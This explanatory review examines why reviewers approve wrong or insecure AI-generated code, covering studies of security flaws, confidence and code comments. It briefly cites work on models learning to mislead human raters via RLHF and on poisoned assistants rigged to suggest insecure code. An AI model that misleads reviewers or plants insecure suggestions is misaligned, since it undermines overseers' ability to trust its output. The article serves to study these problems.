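# Why reviewers accept incorrect AI-generated code, and whether explanations or tests protect them

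## What does it mean to accept wrong code?

AI programming assistants are language models that write code. Some complete a line as the programmer types, others answer in a chat window, and newer ones make whole changes to a project. The reviewer is the person who decides whether the code is right before anyone uses it. This may be a colleague with years on the project or the programmer who requested the code. Reviewers often approve wrong code, and often feel sure it is right. Researchers have studied both the mistake and the confidence, and have tested whether it helps to give reviewers a written explanation of the code or a way to run it.

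The reviewer's job has grown quickly. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes how programmers moved from writing code to supervising it as tools that once suggested single lines came to write, test and debug entire features. In a vendor-sponsored survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of respondents called review the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

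### A function with a bad tie-break

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string, with ties broken alphabetically. The task comes from an experiment by Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*. The code below is invented, but it combines two faults from that study's AI suggestions: a comment about alphabetical tie-breaking above code that didn't do it, and a loop that returned the last of the tied pairs.

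```python
def top_pair(text):
    # Returns the most frequent letter pair.
    # Ties are broken alphabetically.
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    best, most = "", 0
    for pair, n in counts.items():
        if n >= most:
            best, most = pair, n
    return best
```

The function works on the input "abab", which contains ab twice and ba once, and returns "ab". It fails on "agagcaca", where ag and ca occur twice each, so the answer should be "ag". The second loop reaches ag first and stores it with a count of 2. It then reaches ca, which also has a count of 2. Because the loop tests for greater than or equal to, ca replaces ag and the function returns "ca".

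The code never compares two pairs alphabetically, so changing `>=` to `>` would not fix it. The function would then keep whichever tied pair appears first in the string, which gives the correct "ag" on "agagcaca" but the wrong "ca" on "cacaagag".

The comment is an explanation, meaning natural-language text about what code does or why it is right. Rationales in a chat window and descriptions that accompany a change are also explanations. This comment describes the request accurately but misdescribes the code, so a reviewer who checks it against the request will find that the two match.

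A reviewer could run the function instead. A unit test is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and checks the output, for example:

```python
assert top_pair("abab") == "ab"
```

The function passes its tests, but as Lahiri points out, tests cover finitely many inputs, and passing them guarantees nothing about the rest. Even a reviewer who thinks to test a tie can miss the bug. The original code returns the right answer, "ag", for "cacaagag" because the alphabetically first of the tied pairs happens to come last in the string.

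The word `assert` marks an assertion, a line that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Assertions can also sit inside the function. One that constrains the function's result is a postcondition, and it applies to every input the function ever receives. Here is a postcondition that a programmer might put just before the last line:

```python
assert counts[best] == max(counts.values())
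```

It requires the returned pair to be as frequent as any other. That is true of "ca", so the assertion lets the bug through. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, call a postcondition correct if it never raises an error on an input and output that fit the function's description, and incorrect if it does so at least once. By that definition this postcondition is correct. It is also incomplete, since it leaves out the rule about ties. A stricter version would catch the bug:

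```python
assert best == min(p for p in counts
                   if counts[p] == max(counts.values()))
```

This assertion requires the alphabetically first of the most frequent pairs, and it would stop the program on "agagcaca", where two pairs tie. Someone still has to run the program on an input with such a tie and judge whether the assertion itself is right, which is no easier to see at a glance than the fault in the loop.

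Every test also needs an expected answer, and testers call the source of that answer a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. It can be a formal specification or an earlier version of the program. When no such source is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows what the program is for. A careless oracle is worse than none. If someone runs the faulty function on "agagcaca" and copies its output, "ca", into a test as the expected answer, the test will pass until somebody fixes the function, and then it will fail.

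In a team, the function would probably arrive as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that someone reviews before it is merged. *About pull requests*, a help page from GitHub, the largest host of such projects, lists what the reviewer sees: a description, the changed lines, the results of automated checks, and whether the change is ready to merge. For the letter-pair function, the description might repeat the sentence about ties and the check on "abab" would pass, so nothing on the page would look wrong.

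To study how often reviewers accept wrong code, researchers need to know which programs are wrong. They call this the ground truth. Barr and colleagues treat it as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Experimenters settle for an answer that they fix independently of the participants. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) counted a program as correct if it passed every test supplied with its problem, 34 on average. They would have counted a faulty program as correct if none of those tests exposed the fault.

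Ground truth also requires a definite request. In Lahiri's example, the request is to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want every repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. Neither program is wrong until the user specifies which result they want. The letter-pair request includes the rule for ties, so "ca" is an error.

### Writing, judging, and judging with an explanation

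Experiments on AI-generated code put people in one of three situations, and discussions of the results often run them together.

In some studies, participants write code with an assistant, deciding what to ask and what to keep, and researchers examine the final program. This is close to real work, but a bad result is hard to interpret. If the letter-pair function mishandles ties, the programmer may have misjudged a faulty suggestion, or may have noticed the fault and run out of time to fix it. To address this, Ferdowsi and colleagues used two kinds of task. In some, participants prompted the assistant however they liked. In others, everyone got the same five ready-made suggestions, so luck with the assistant could not explain who did well.

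Other participants judge finished programs. The researchers choose the programs, know which are wrong, and record a verdict on each. Wen and colleagues gave computer science and engineering students a problem and a program that a model had written to solve it. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. This measures judgement much more directly, but it is further from ordinary work because the reviewer did not request the code and will never have to use or maintain it.

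In the remaining experiments, participants judge something that comes with an explanation. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers have to show the same item without it to comparable people. Kaufman and Murali did this with 86 Python programmers, who saw a function and a postcondition, with or without a comment describing the postcondition. The comment was either accurate, too strict, too loose, or wrong in both directions. Participants judged the postcondition and assumed the function was correct, so the results apply to explanations of whole programs only by analogy.

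These differences limit what we can conclude from a result. If programmers with an assistant produce more bugs than programmers without one, the reason may be that they saw more bad code, rather than that they judged it poorly. And if every reviewer in an experiment sees an explanation, we can't tell whether the explanations contributed to their mistakes.

### Counting approvals

Take two invented reviewers, Ana and Ben. Each judges the same 100 programs, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

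| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs approved | 76 | 64 |
| Correct programs rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong programs approved | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong programs rejected | 16 | 4 |

The approval rate is the share of all programs that a reviewer approves, which is 80% for both Ana and Ben. The error rate is the share of verdicts that are mistaken, which is 8% for Ana and 32% for Ben. The false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the reviewer approves, which is 20% for Ana (4 of 20) and 80% for Ben (16 of 20).

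So a good reviewer and a useless one can have the same high approval rate. Ben approves 80% of the correct programs and 80% of the wrong ones. Someone who approved 80% of programs at random, without reading them, would expect the same figures. Of the programs Ben approves, 20% are wrong, the same proportion as before the review.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of research on AI advice. People who go along with an accurate system will usually be right, but that doesn't show they can tell its good advice from its bad. Accepting the system's output when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. Ana overrelies 4 times and Ben 16 times.

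Signal detection theory puts a number on the difference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people who receive advice from an AI system, using two rates: the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of incorrect advice that they accept. The ability to tell the two apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Ana's rates are 95% and 20%, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Ben's are 80% and 80%, which gives zero. A separate quantity, the response bias, is minus the average of the two z values, and it records how readily a person accepts anything at all. It is about −0.4 for Ana and −0.8 for Ben, where a negative number means a leaning towards acceptance. An approval rate mixes ability and leaning with the quality of the code, and nobody can separate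 them again from that one figure.

The error rate can also mislead, because it depends on how many of the programs are correct. A third reviewer who approves all 100 programs without opening them makes 20 mistakes, fewer than Ben's 32. If the assistant improves until 98 of every 100 programs are correct, the same habit yields an error rate of 2%, while the false positive rate stays at 100%. The false positive rate isn't enough by itself either, since a reviewer who rejects every program scores 0%. A fair test of reviewers therefore needs both correct and incorrect programs, with a separate error rate for each.

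Papers use conflicting terms for accepting wrong code. *Beyond AI advice* calls accepting something wrong a "false alarm". *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses "miss" for the belief that a faulty program has passed, and "false alarm" for the opposite mistake, the belief that a good program has failed. Wen and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of wrong programs that people judge correct, which is the false alarm rate in the first paper's terms and the miss rate in the second's.

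Calibration is the match between a reviewer's confidence and accuracy. The usual test, as given in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), is whether a person is right in about 70% of all the judgements they report with 70% confidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both report 90% confidence in every verdict. Ana is right 92 times in 100, so her confidence closely matches her accuracy, while Ben is right 68 times and is badly overconfident. On the 20 wrong programs alone, both are overconfident, since Ana is right 80% of the time and Ben 20%.

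Good calibration doesn't prove that a reviewer is skilled. If 80% of the code is correct, a reviewer who approves everything and reports 80% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but catches no bugs.

Real experiments measure confidence more roughly than this. Wen and colleagues had people choose from five levels of confidence that a program was correct, from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. Their bonus payments discouraged people from choosing 50%, so they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. Kaufman and Murali asked for a verdict and a separate confidence rating from 0 to 5. Such ratings can show whether people feel surer when they are right than when they are wrong, but a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy.

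When a reviewer mistakenly approves wrong code, the code goes into use and the approval can become training data for the next model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the method behind one code editor's suggestions, using an example reward of 0.75 for each suggestion a user accepts and −0.25 for each one a user rejects. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 its training data would include "outputs accepted or modified by you", for users of its individual Copilot plans who do not opt out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a stand-in for them, rate highly, so a bug that the rater misses earns the same reward as correct code.

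## Do programmers with AI assistants write less secure code and trust it more?

The letter-pair function fails on ordinary input, so its user has some chance of noticing. A program with a security flaw can behave perfectly for every ordinary user and fail only when somebody attacks it, which makes the flaw much harder for a reviewer to see. The claim that AI assistants lead programmers to write more of these flaws, and to feel surer of their code, comes largely from an experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*

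The researchers recruited students at two US universities and a few professionals from four companies. After excluding people who quit or failed a screening question, they had 47 participants, two thirds of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 33 people to use the assistant and 14 to work without it, choosing the uneven split so that they could watch more people use it. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems were about security.

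The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. Participants typed a prompt into a side window and copied any output they liked into their own program. The tool supplied code without justifications, so the results concern trust in the code itself.

Participants attempted six tasks, and the researchers discarded one because its wording was too vague. For each of the other five, two of the researchers listed every mistake in the answers, ranked the mistakes by severity, and wrote definitions of "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure". Two raters then graded each answer. Their agreement on security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They graded correctness separately, so an answer could be graded correct but insecure.

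### Five tasks

The table gives the share of each group whose answers were secure or insecure. The remaining answers were partially secure, had only minor faults, or were too incomplete to grade.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
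| Open files in one directory only | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% or 7% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

Encryption produced the widest gap. Some assisted participants used a substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another and which a patient person can break by hand. Others left out authentication, which lets a recipient check whether anyone has altered the message. Participant 1010, who had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class, received code that used a sound cipher but didn't return the tag needed for this check. The participant thought the tag was unnecessary and submitted the answer.

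The second task involved a digital signature, which shows who wrote a message. The signing method needs a fresh, unpredictable number for every signature, because an attacker who can predict that number can work out the secret key. The assistant tended to pick libraries with an unsafe source of randomness, often ones whose documentation included a warning against relying on them. Only 1 of the 33 assisted participants wrote a secure answer, compared with 3 of the 14 in the control group. The raters classed answers with unsafe randomness as "partially secure", and the share of these was similar in both groups (61% with the assistant, 64% without). The raters couldn't grade the other 36% of assisted answers, compared with 14% in the control group.

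Participant 1008 had been programming for 44 years but had never taken a security class. The assistant's signing function worked but lacked an import statement. The participant used the error messages to identify the missing library, wrote tests, and submitted the code after they passed. The tests confirmed that the function signed messages correctly, but they couldn't detect a weak random number used to produce a valid signature.

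In the third task, participants wrote a function that was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir". The assistant's code often checked only that the requested path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../private" passes this check, even though the two dots lead back out of the directory. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, also gets past it. The fix is to work out where the path leads before deciding whether to open the file. Participants who did this either already knew the technique or found it on the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched the web less.

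The database task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a table. If the program pastes the name straight into a database command, a user can type a "name" that ends the command and starts another, perhaps one that deletes the table. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard defence is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the data separately. The assistant often wrote a working command by pasting the data into it, and participant 1042 copied one such answer into the editor.

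The C task asked participants to turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". The assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. Assisted participants made more integer overflow mistakes, in which a number is too large for the space reserved for it, than unassisted participants, but fewer of their answers were insecure overall. Participant 1045 eventually got a solution from the assistant that passed the participant's own tests, but it had an integer overflow and reserved too little memory for the text.

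### How strong is the security result?

Perry and colleagues conclude that people with the AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code. The results point in that direction on four of the five tasks, but the statistical evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the assistant made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In simple comparisons of the two groups, the p-value is 0.017 for the gap in insecure encryption answers and 0.039 for the gap in secure signing answers. But only four signing answers were secure across both groups, and the chi-squared test that produced the 0.039 is unreliable with counts that small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.07.

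The SQL result has a more basic problem, which is that the paper gives two different figures for the control group. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted group had injection flaws, against 7% of the control group, with a p-value of 0.041. Their results table puts the control group's figure at 21%, and only that number makes the group's answers add up to 100%. The control group had 14 people, so 7% is 1 person and 21% is 3. A chi-squared test with 1 person reproduces the published p-value. With 3 people, the p-value is about 0.3, which is no evidence of a difference.

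The researchers also used regressions to estimate the assistant's effect while controlling for each person's student status, years of programming and security classes. Running several such tests raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so they applied a correction that lowered the p-value required for significance. No task met the corrected threshold. The encryption task came closest, with a p-value of 0.018 against a threshold of 0.01, and the other tasks were not close.

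Pooling all five tasks gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The estimated effect is large, with the odds of a secure answer a little over half as high with the assistant as without it, but the estimate is imprecise. Another weakness is that the pooled model includes up to five answers from the same person, which probably resemble one another, while an ordinary regression treats them as independent.

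The control group had only 14 people, so each person counts for seven percentage points, and a real effect of moderate size could easily miss the threshold for statistical significance. The results therefore don't show that the assistant was harmless. The experiment gave good reason to suspect harm from that assistant on tasks where the obvious solution is insecure, among people who were mostly students.

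### Who felt sure of their code?

After the tasks, participants rated how much they agreed that they had solved each one securely. The average rating was higher in the group with the assistant on all five tasks. Among participants with incorrect answers, those with the assistant also rated their answers as more correct than those in the control group did, on every task except the directory one.

Greater trust in the code is the more troubling half of the claim, because a programmer who doubts an answer can still look for help, but it has been tested less. Perry and colleagues report averages without a significance test, and some of those averages cover very few people. Among people whose encryption answers were insecure, those with the assistant averaged 3.5 for belief in their security and those without it averaged 2.0, but only two people in the control group had written an insecure answer.

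Participants who wrote insecure solutions trusted the assistant more. On the directory task, their trust in it to produce secure code averaged 4.0, compared with 1.5 for participants with secure solutions. On the signing task the figures were 3.53 and 1.0, but the 1.0 comes from the only assisted participant who wrote a secure solution.

Distrust of the assistant may protect people, or knowledge of security may produce both the distrust and the better code. On the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs and those with it copied 9%. On the database task the figures were 25% and 7%, but the two groups barely differed on the other three tasks. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, so the people who wrote them had usually rewritten its code.

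Participants often trusted the assistant for reasons that were sensible in general but wrong for the task. One was weak in JavaScript and assumed the assistant was better at it. Another trusted the code because it used library functions. Using a library is normally good practice in cryptography, but on the signing task the flaw was the choice of library.

### Does the security gap appear elsewhere?

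Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, reached a different answer with a model from the same family. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker overwrite data. Half the students saw the model's suggestions in grey text as they typed. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading every submission together, without knowing which group it came from.

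The assisted students had 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, against 2.09 for the others, but they had fewer per line of code because they wrote more lines. The researchers tested whether the assisted group was at most 10% worse, not whether the groups differed. Medical researchers use the same kind of test to check that a new treatment's side effects are tolerable, and the 10% margin was a judgement. For severe flaws per line, the result was significant among functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed significance among functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). This supports the conclusion that the assisted students' code was not much worse in this setting, but doesn't quite support the researchers' statement that such assistants introduce no new security risks.

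The study's most useful finding may be that, in the assisted group, flaws were about as common in the model's code as in the code students wrote themselves. Students had typed 60% of the code and 63% of the flaws. Using the assistant therefore replaced some of the students' flaws with the model's, and the total hardly changed.

The two experiments may have reached different results because an assistant's effect on security depends on what the programmer would have done without it. In C, the students were already making about two severe flaws per function, and the C task in Perry and colleagues' experiment also showed no clear harm. In Python, a programmer without the assistant might have looked up how to check a file path and found good advice. This explanation fits the results, but neither experiment tested it.

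*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2023) reports a result in the opposite direction. Twenty-five participants solved two problems in C, and those using GitHub Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, generally wrote more secure solutions to the harder one. With so few participants, this is weak evidence at best, but it makes it less likely that AI assistants always lead to less secure code.

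A larger test with professionals came in July 2026. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 developers through a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. The researchers balanced the order and which task was done with Copilot. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account through Google's authorisation system. The researchers told everyone in advance that they would grade security as well as function.

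No graded solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Every program for the first task failed to check that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could intercept the connection. Developers also chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or left the version unspecified in 19 of the 22 programs written without Copilot and 18 of the 22 written with it. On the Gmail task, every graded program stored the application's secret in readable form and lacked several standard protections against hijacked logins.

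Copilot had no significant effect on these flaws. But everybody failed under a standard that counted a single omission as failure, so the experiment couldn't show whether one group failed more. Copilot did help developers produce working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. Copilot therefore doubled the number of working programs, all of them insecure. A company that measured only the rate of flaws per program would miss this increase in insecure programs.

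The clearest evidence of harm comes from assistants that researchers rigged to suggest insecure code. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh and colleagues (2023) watched 30 professional developers use such tools and found that the tools strongly influenced the security of the finished code. The study shows that developers will accept bad suggestions, but it can't measure how often ordinary assistants make them.

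Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and likewise found both improvements and risks in security and correctness. They point to the prompt, how the task is specified and the developer's expertise as major influences.

### Programmers seldom ask for security

Programmers rarely mention security in their prompts. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, about 1% of prompts mentioned it, although all the participants knew what the problems were about. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, seven of the 44 professionals wrote a prompt that mentioned security, and five of the seven had copied the words from the task description.

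Coding agents, which can write and edit whole projects, haven't obviously changed this. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them work with an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, though they had discussed it minutes earlier. Two caught a problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code took a user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

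These sessions had no comparison group, so they can't show that the agent made things worse. One developer also said the result was good enough for a study but wouldn't have been at work. Still, the developers had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it, and years of experience didn't distinguish the two who caught a problem from the rest.

Mousavi and colleagues returned to the saved Copilot sessions and added a single request to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. On the encrypted connection task, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version and 42% of the missing server checks. On the Gmail task, it recommended storing secrets more securely but missed several other flaws. The insecurity therefore came partly from what the developers asked for and partly from the model's failure to detect flaws.

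Instructions to the programmer have a similar effect. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, asked 21 students and then 80 freelancers to build the part of a website that stores new users' passwords. The researchers told some participants to store the passwords securely, some to use an AI tool, some to do both and some to do neither. They scored each solution from 0 to 7. Among the freelancers, security instructions raised scores significantly, and people told both to use AI and to consider security outscored people who used no AI. That second difference may partly reflect who chose to use AI, since all participants were free to use it.

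In two of the student sessions, ChatGPT's first suggestion was more secure than the code the student submitted. ChatGPT offered one student a strong method for protecting passwords along with several other suggestions, and the student adopted all of them except the password protection. Another student got a good recommendation but couldn't install the library it needed. When the student asked for a method that didn't need a library, ChatGPT supplied a weaker one, and the final solution scored 2 out of 7.

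The habit of ignoring security predates AI assistants. Yardim and colleagues modelled their work on an experiment from before these tools were common, in which students stored passwords as plain text unless someone told them not to.

### Confidence with and without an assistant

If the assistant itself made people overconfident, confidence should be higher with it than without it. Mousavi and colleagues can test this better than Perry and colleagues could, because every developer worked both with and without Copilot and the groups were equal in size. After each task, developers said they believed they had solved it securely in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it.

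On the encrypted connection task, fewer developers were confident that their code was secure with Copilot (14 of 22) than without it (17 of 22). On the Gmail task the numbers were reversed, perhaps because many unaided developers hadn't got their program to work. Fewer people explicitly disagreed that their code was secure with Copilot than without it (3 against 8 over both tasks), but Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these ratings. Overconfidence was common with or without the assistant.

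Warnings don't reliably stop programmers from trusting insecure suggestions. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave freelancers a ChatGPT-like assistant altered to recommend MD5, an obsolete way to protect passwords. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines all improved awareness, but 32% of the people notified that the recommendation was insecure accepted a weak solution and believed it was secure, often with confidence.

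Programmers' stated trust in AI tools is a poor guide to whether they check the code. In Yardim and colleagues' interviews, 14 of 21 students said they didn't trust security advice from AI tools, and many stressed the need to check it. But screen recordings show that only two students checked every piece of code before adopting it. This casts doubt on the idea that distrust protected the successful participants in Perry and colleagues' experiment, because distrust can only help if it leads people to check the code and they know what to check for.

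The claim has therefore held up in part. Programmers do accept insecure code from assistants and often believe it is secure. Studies have now found this among professionals as well as students, and with chat assistants as well as Codex. But the effect of having an assistant on code security has varied with the task, the tool and the instructions, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that assistants make code less secure. The effect may also differ with models released in 2026, which none of these experiments used. The weakest evidence is for the original finding that people with an assistant are more confident than people without one. It rests on averages from 47 people that weren't tested for statistical significance, and the one later experiment that compared the same developers with and without an assistant found no significant difference in confidence.

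## Do written explanations help people find errors?

The assistant in Perry and colleagues' experiment supplied code without explaining it. Current models routinely explain their code, and some people use the explanation to decide whether the code is right. Several of the scientists in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) described doing this. The paper calls the habit circular, because the explanation is also unverified until someone checks it against an outside source. But many of these scientists had turned to an assistant because they couldn't use the documentation.

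An unverified explanation might still help by directing the reader to the line that matters or revealing that the model misunderstood the request. Research on ordinary code comments gives only limited support for this. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Commenting source code* (2021) summarises an experiment in which 277 programmers fixed and extended existing code. The type of comment had no significant effect on how many of them got the tasks right. *The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) still describes the benefit of comments as debated.

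### A wrong assertion that almost everyone accepted

The most direct test with AI-generated material is Kaufman and Murali's experiment on postconditions. They took 26 short Python functions from HumanEval, a set of problems that OpenAI wrote to test code-writing models, and chose one correct and one incorrect postcondition for each, both written by older OpenAI models. Each postcondition had five versions, one without a comment and four with a comment that was exact, too strict, incomplete, or both too strict and incomplete. This made 260 items. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each worked through ten items in an online survey that also showed them the function and a short description of its purpose.

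One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition is below, with shortened variable names. The input lists are `a` and `b`, and `ret` is the returned list.

```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in a
                      if v in b and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

The assertion does not guard against repeats in `a`, because the count at the end applies to the returned list. It still seems to cover the whole description, because it sorts the elements, keeps only those in both lists, and ends with a count that looks like a guard against repeats.

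Suppose `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion goes through `a` and keeps the first 1, because 1 is in `b` and occurs once in the returned list. It keeps the second 1 for the same reason and drops the 2. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and wrongly raises an error because they differ.

Only 10% of the participants who judged this assertion recognised that it was incorrect. The correct version did far better, with 92% recognising it:

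```python
assert (all(v in a and v in b for v in ret)
        and ret == sorted(set(ret)))
```

Participants who tried the two examples in the function's description would have learned nothing about the fault. The incorrect assertion passes both because neither has a repeated element in its first list.

The correct assertion is incomplete, since an empty list always satisfies it. It would approve a function that returned an empty list every time.

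This pair of assertions produced the widest gap in the experiment. After removing rushed answers, the researchers had only 719 judgements, or about 14 per assertion, so the 10% may well be one person out of ten. The pattern was reversed on a function called `match_parens`, where 82% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion as incorrect and only 18% recognised the correct one as correct.

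### Equal confidence in right and wrong verdicts

Across all the functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The odds of judging an assertion correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.94 times as high for correct assertions as for incorrect ones (p < 0.001).

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They did no better than a coin toss at recognising incorrect assertions, but they weren't guessing overall, since they accepted correct assertions more often. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, which is much closer to Ben's 0 than to Ana's 2.5, and a response bias of about −0.3, a moderate leaning towards acceptance.

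Participants were about as confident when they misjudged an assertion as when they judged it correctly. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 in both cases, whether the assertion itself was correct or incorrect. A team that rechecked only the judgments its reviewers felt unsure about would therefore miss most of these errors. Choosing more experienced reviewers might not help either, since Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

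The researchers designed the experiment to study comments and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only when they began the analysis. A result found that way should be confirmed with new data, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but in a further analysis the researchers found no sign that this explained the gap.

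### What the comments changed

Participants' verdicts were not significantly more accurate with a comment than without one, even when the comment was exact. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that comments would improve verdicts, depending on the quality of the comment. Participants took 105 to 115 seconds per item with a comment and 94 seconds without.

One possible reason is that an exact comment describes an assertion as written, including its faults. For the incorrect assertion about shared elements, such a comment would have to convey that repeats in the first list are kept. The reader would still have to notice that this conflicts with the function's description.

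Of the three kinds of faulty comment, only incomplete ones, which leave out a condition that the assertion contains, did statistically significant harm. For the correct assertion above, the incomplete comment described the result as sorted and made up of elements from both lists, but omitted that the elements are unique. The odds of a correct verdict were 0.58 times as high with an incomplete comment as with an exact one (p = 0.037). Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments, and the odds ratio implies roughly 67% with exact ones. Accuracy without any comment was 62.7%, but the researchers treat the difference from incomplete comments as anecdotal.

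Incomplete comments also made people more confident. Confidence averaged 4.25 out of 5 with them and 3.99 without any comment (p = 0.005).

The paper's abstract attributes both effects to "low-quality explanations", which is broader than the results allow. The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy from comments that were too strict or wrong in both ways. The loss from incomplete comments is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons. They argue they didn't need to, since a single statistical model covered all the kinds of comment. A simple correction for the three kinds of faulty comment would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the loss of accuracy would no longer be significant. The rise in confidence would remain significant even after correcting for all four kinds of comment. This is fairly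 good evidence that incomplete comments make people more confident in their verdicts, but weaker evidence that they make those verdicts less accurate.

Three quarters of the comments in this experiment were deliberately faulty, probably a higher share than a reviewer would meet today. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the development of a project written entirely by AI, and rated 91.1% of Claude's explanations of existing mechanisms and 89.3% of its diagnoses of problems as accurate. Roughly one response in four or five still contained at least one inaccuracy. If most explanations are now accurate, the experiment's result for exact comments is the better guide to current practice, and those comments brought no significant improvement.

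### How developers reached a verdict

People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while people who accepted one took 97. Times differed little for correct assertions, with right verdicts taking 103 seconds and wrong ones 108. One possible explanation is that slowing down helps reviewers catch more errors.

A follow-up study suggests that developers may have taken the extra time partly because they had already noticed something odd. Kaufman and Murali asked ten other developers to think aloud as they judged assertions for five of the functions, each with an exact comment. In 29 of the 50 responses, the developer judged the assertion incorrect, and in 18 of those 29 the developer had worked through an input that would make it fail. But in 14 of those 18, the developer was already suspicious and used the input to confirm the problem. One developer remarked that an assertion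 "doesn't look right" and only then worked through a case. Looking for a failing input takes time, and people who notice nothing odd seldom start, so telling them to spend longer might only make them reread the code.

In 31 of the 50 responses, developers began with the English text and then read the code to confirm their understanding. They often checked the assertion against the description one condition at a time. This worked well when the fault was a missing condition. For the function `any_int`, one developer noticed that the assertion did not check that the inputs were integers. In the main experiment, 75% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion for this function and 82% recognised the correct one.

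The same method works much less well when every condition seems to be present but one of them does the wrong thing. The shared-elements assertion is one example. Another from the paper is for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. To avoid comparing a number with itself, a model wrote an assertion that skips any two numbers with equal values, when it should have compared their positions in the list. The assertion therefore ignores the two numbers in [2, 2], which are as close as they can be. Only 18% of participants in the main experiment recognised the incorrect assertion for this function.

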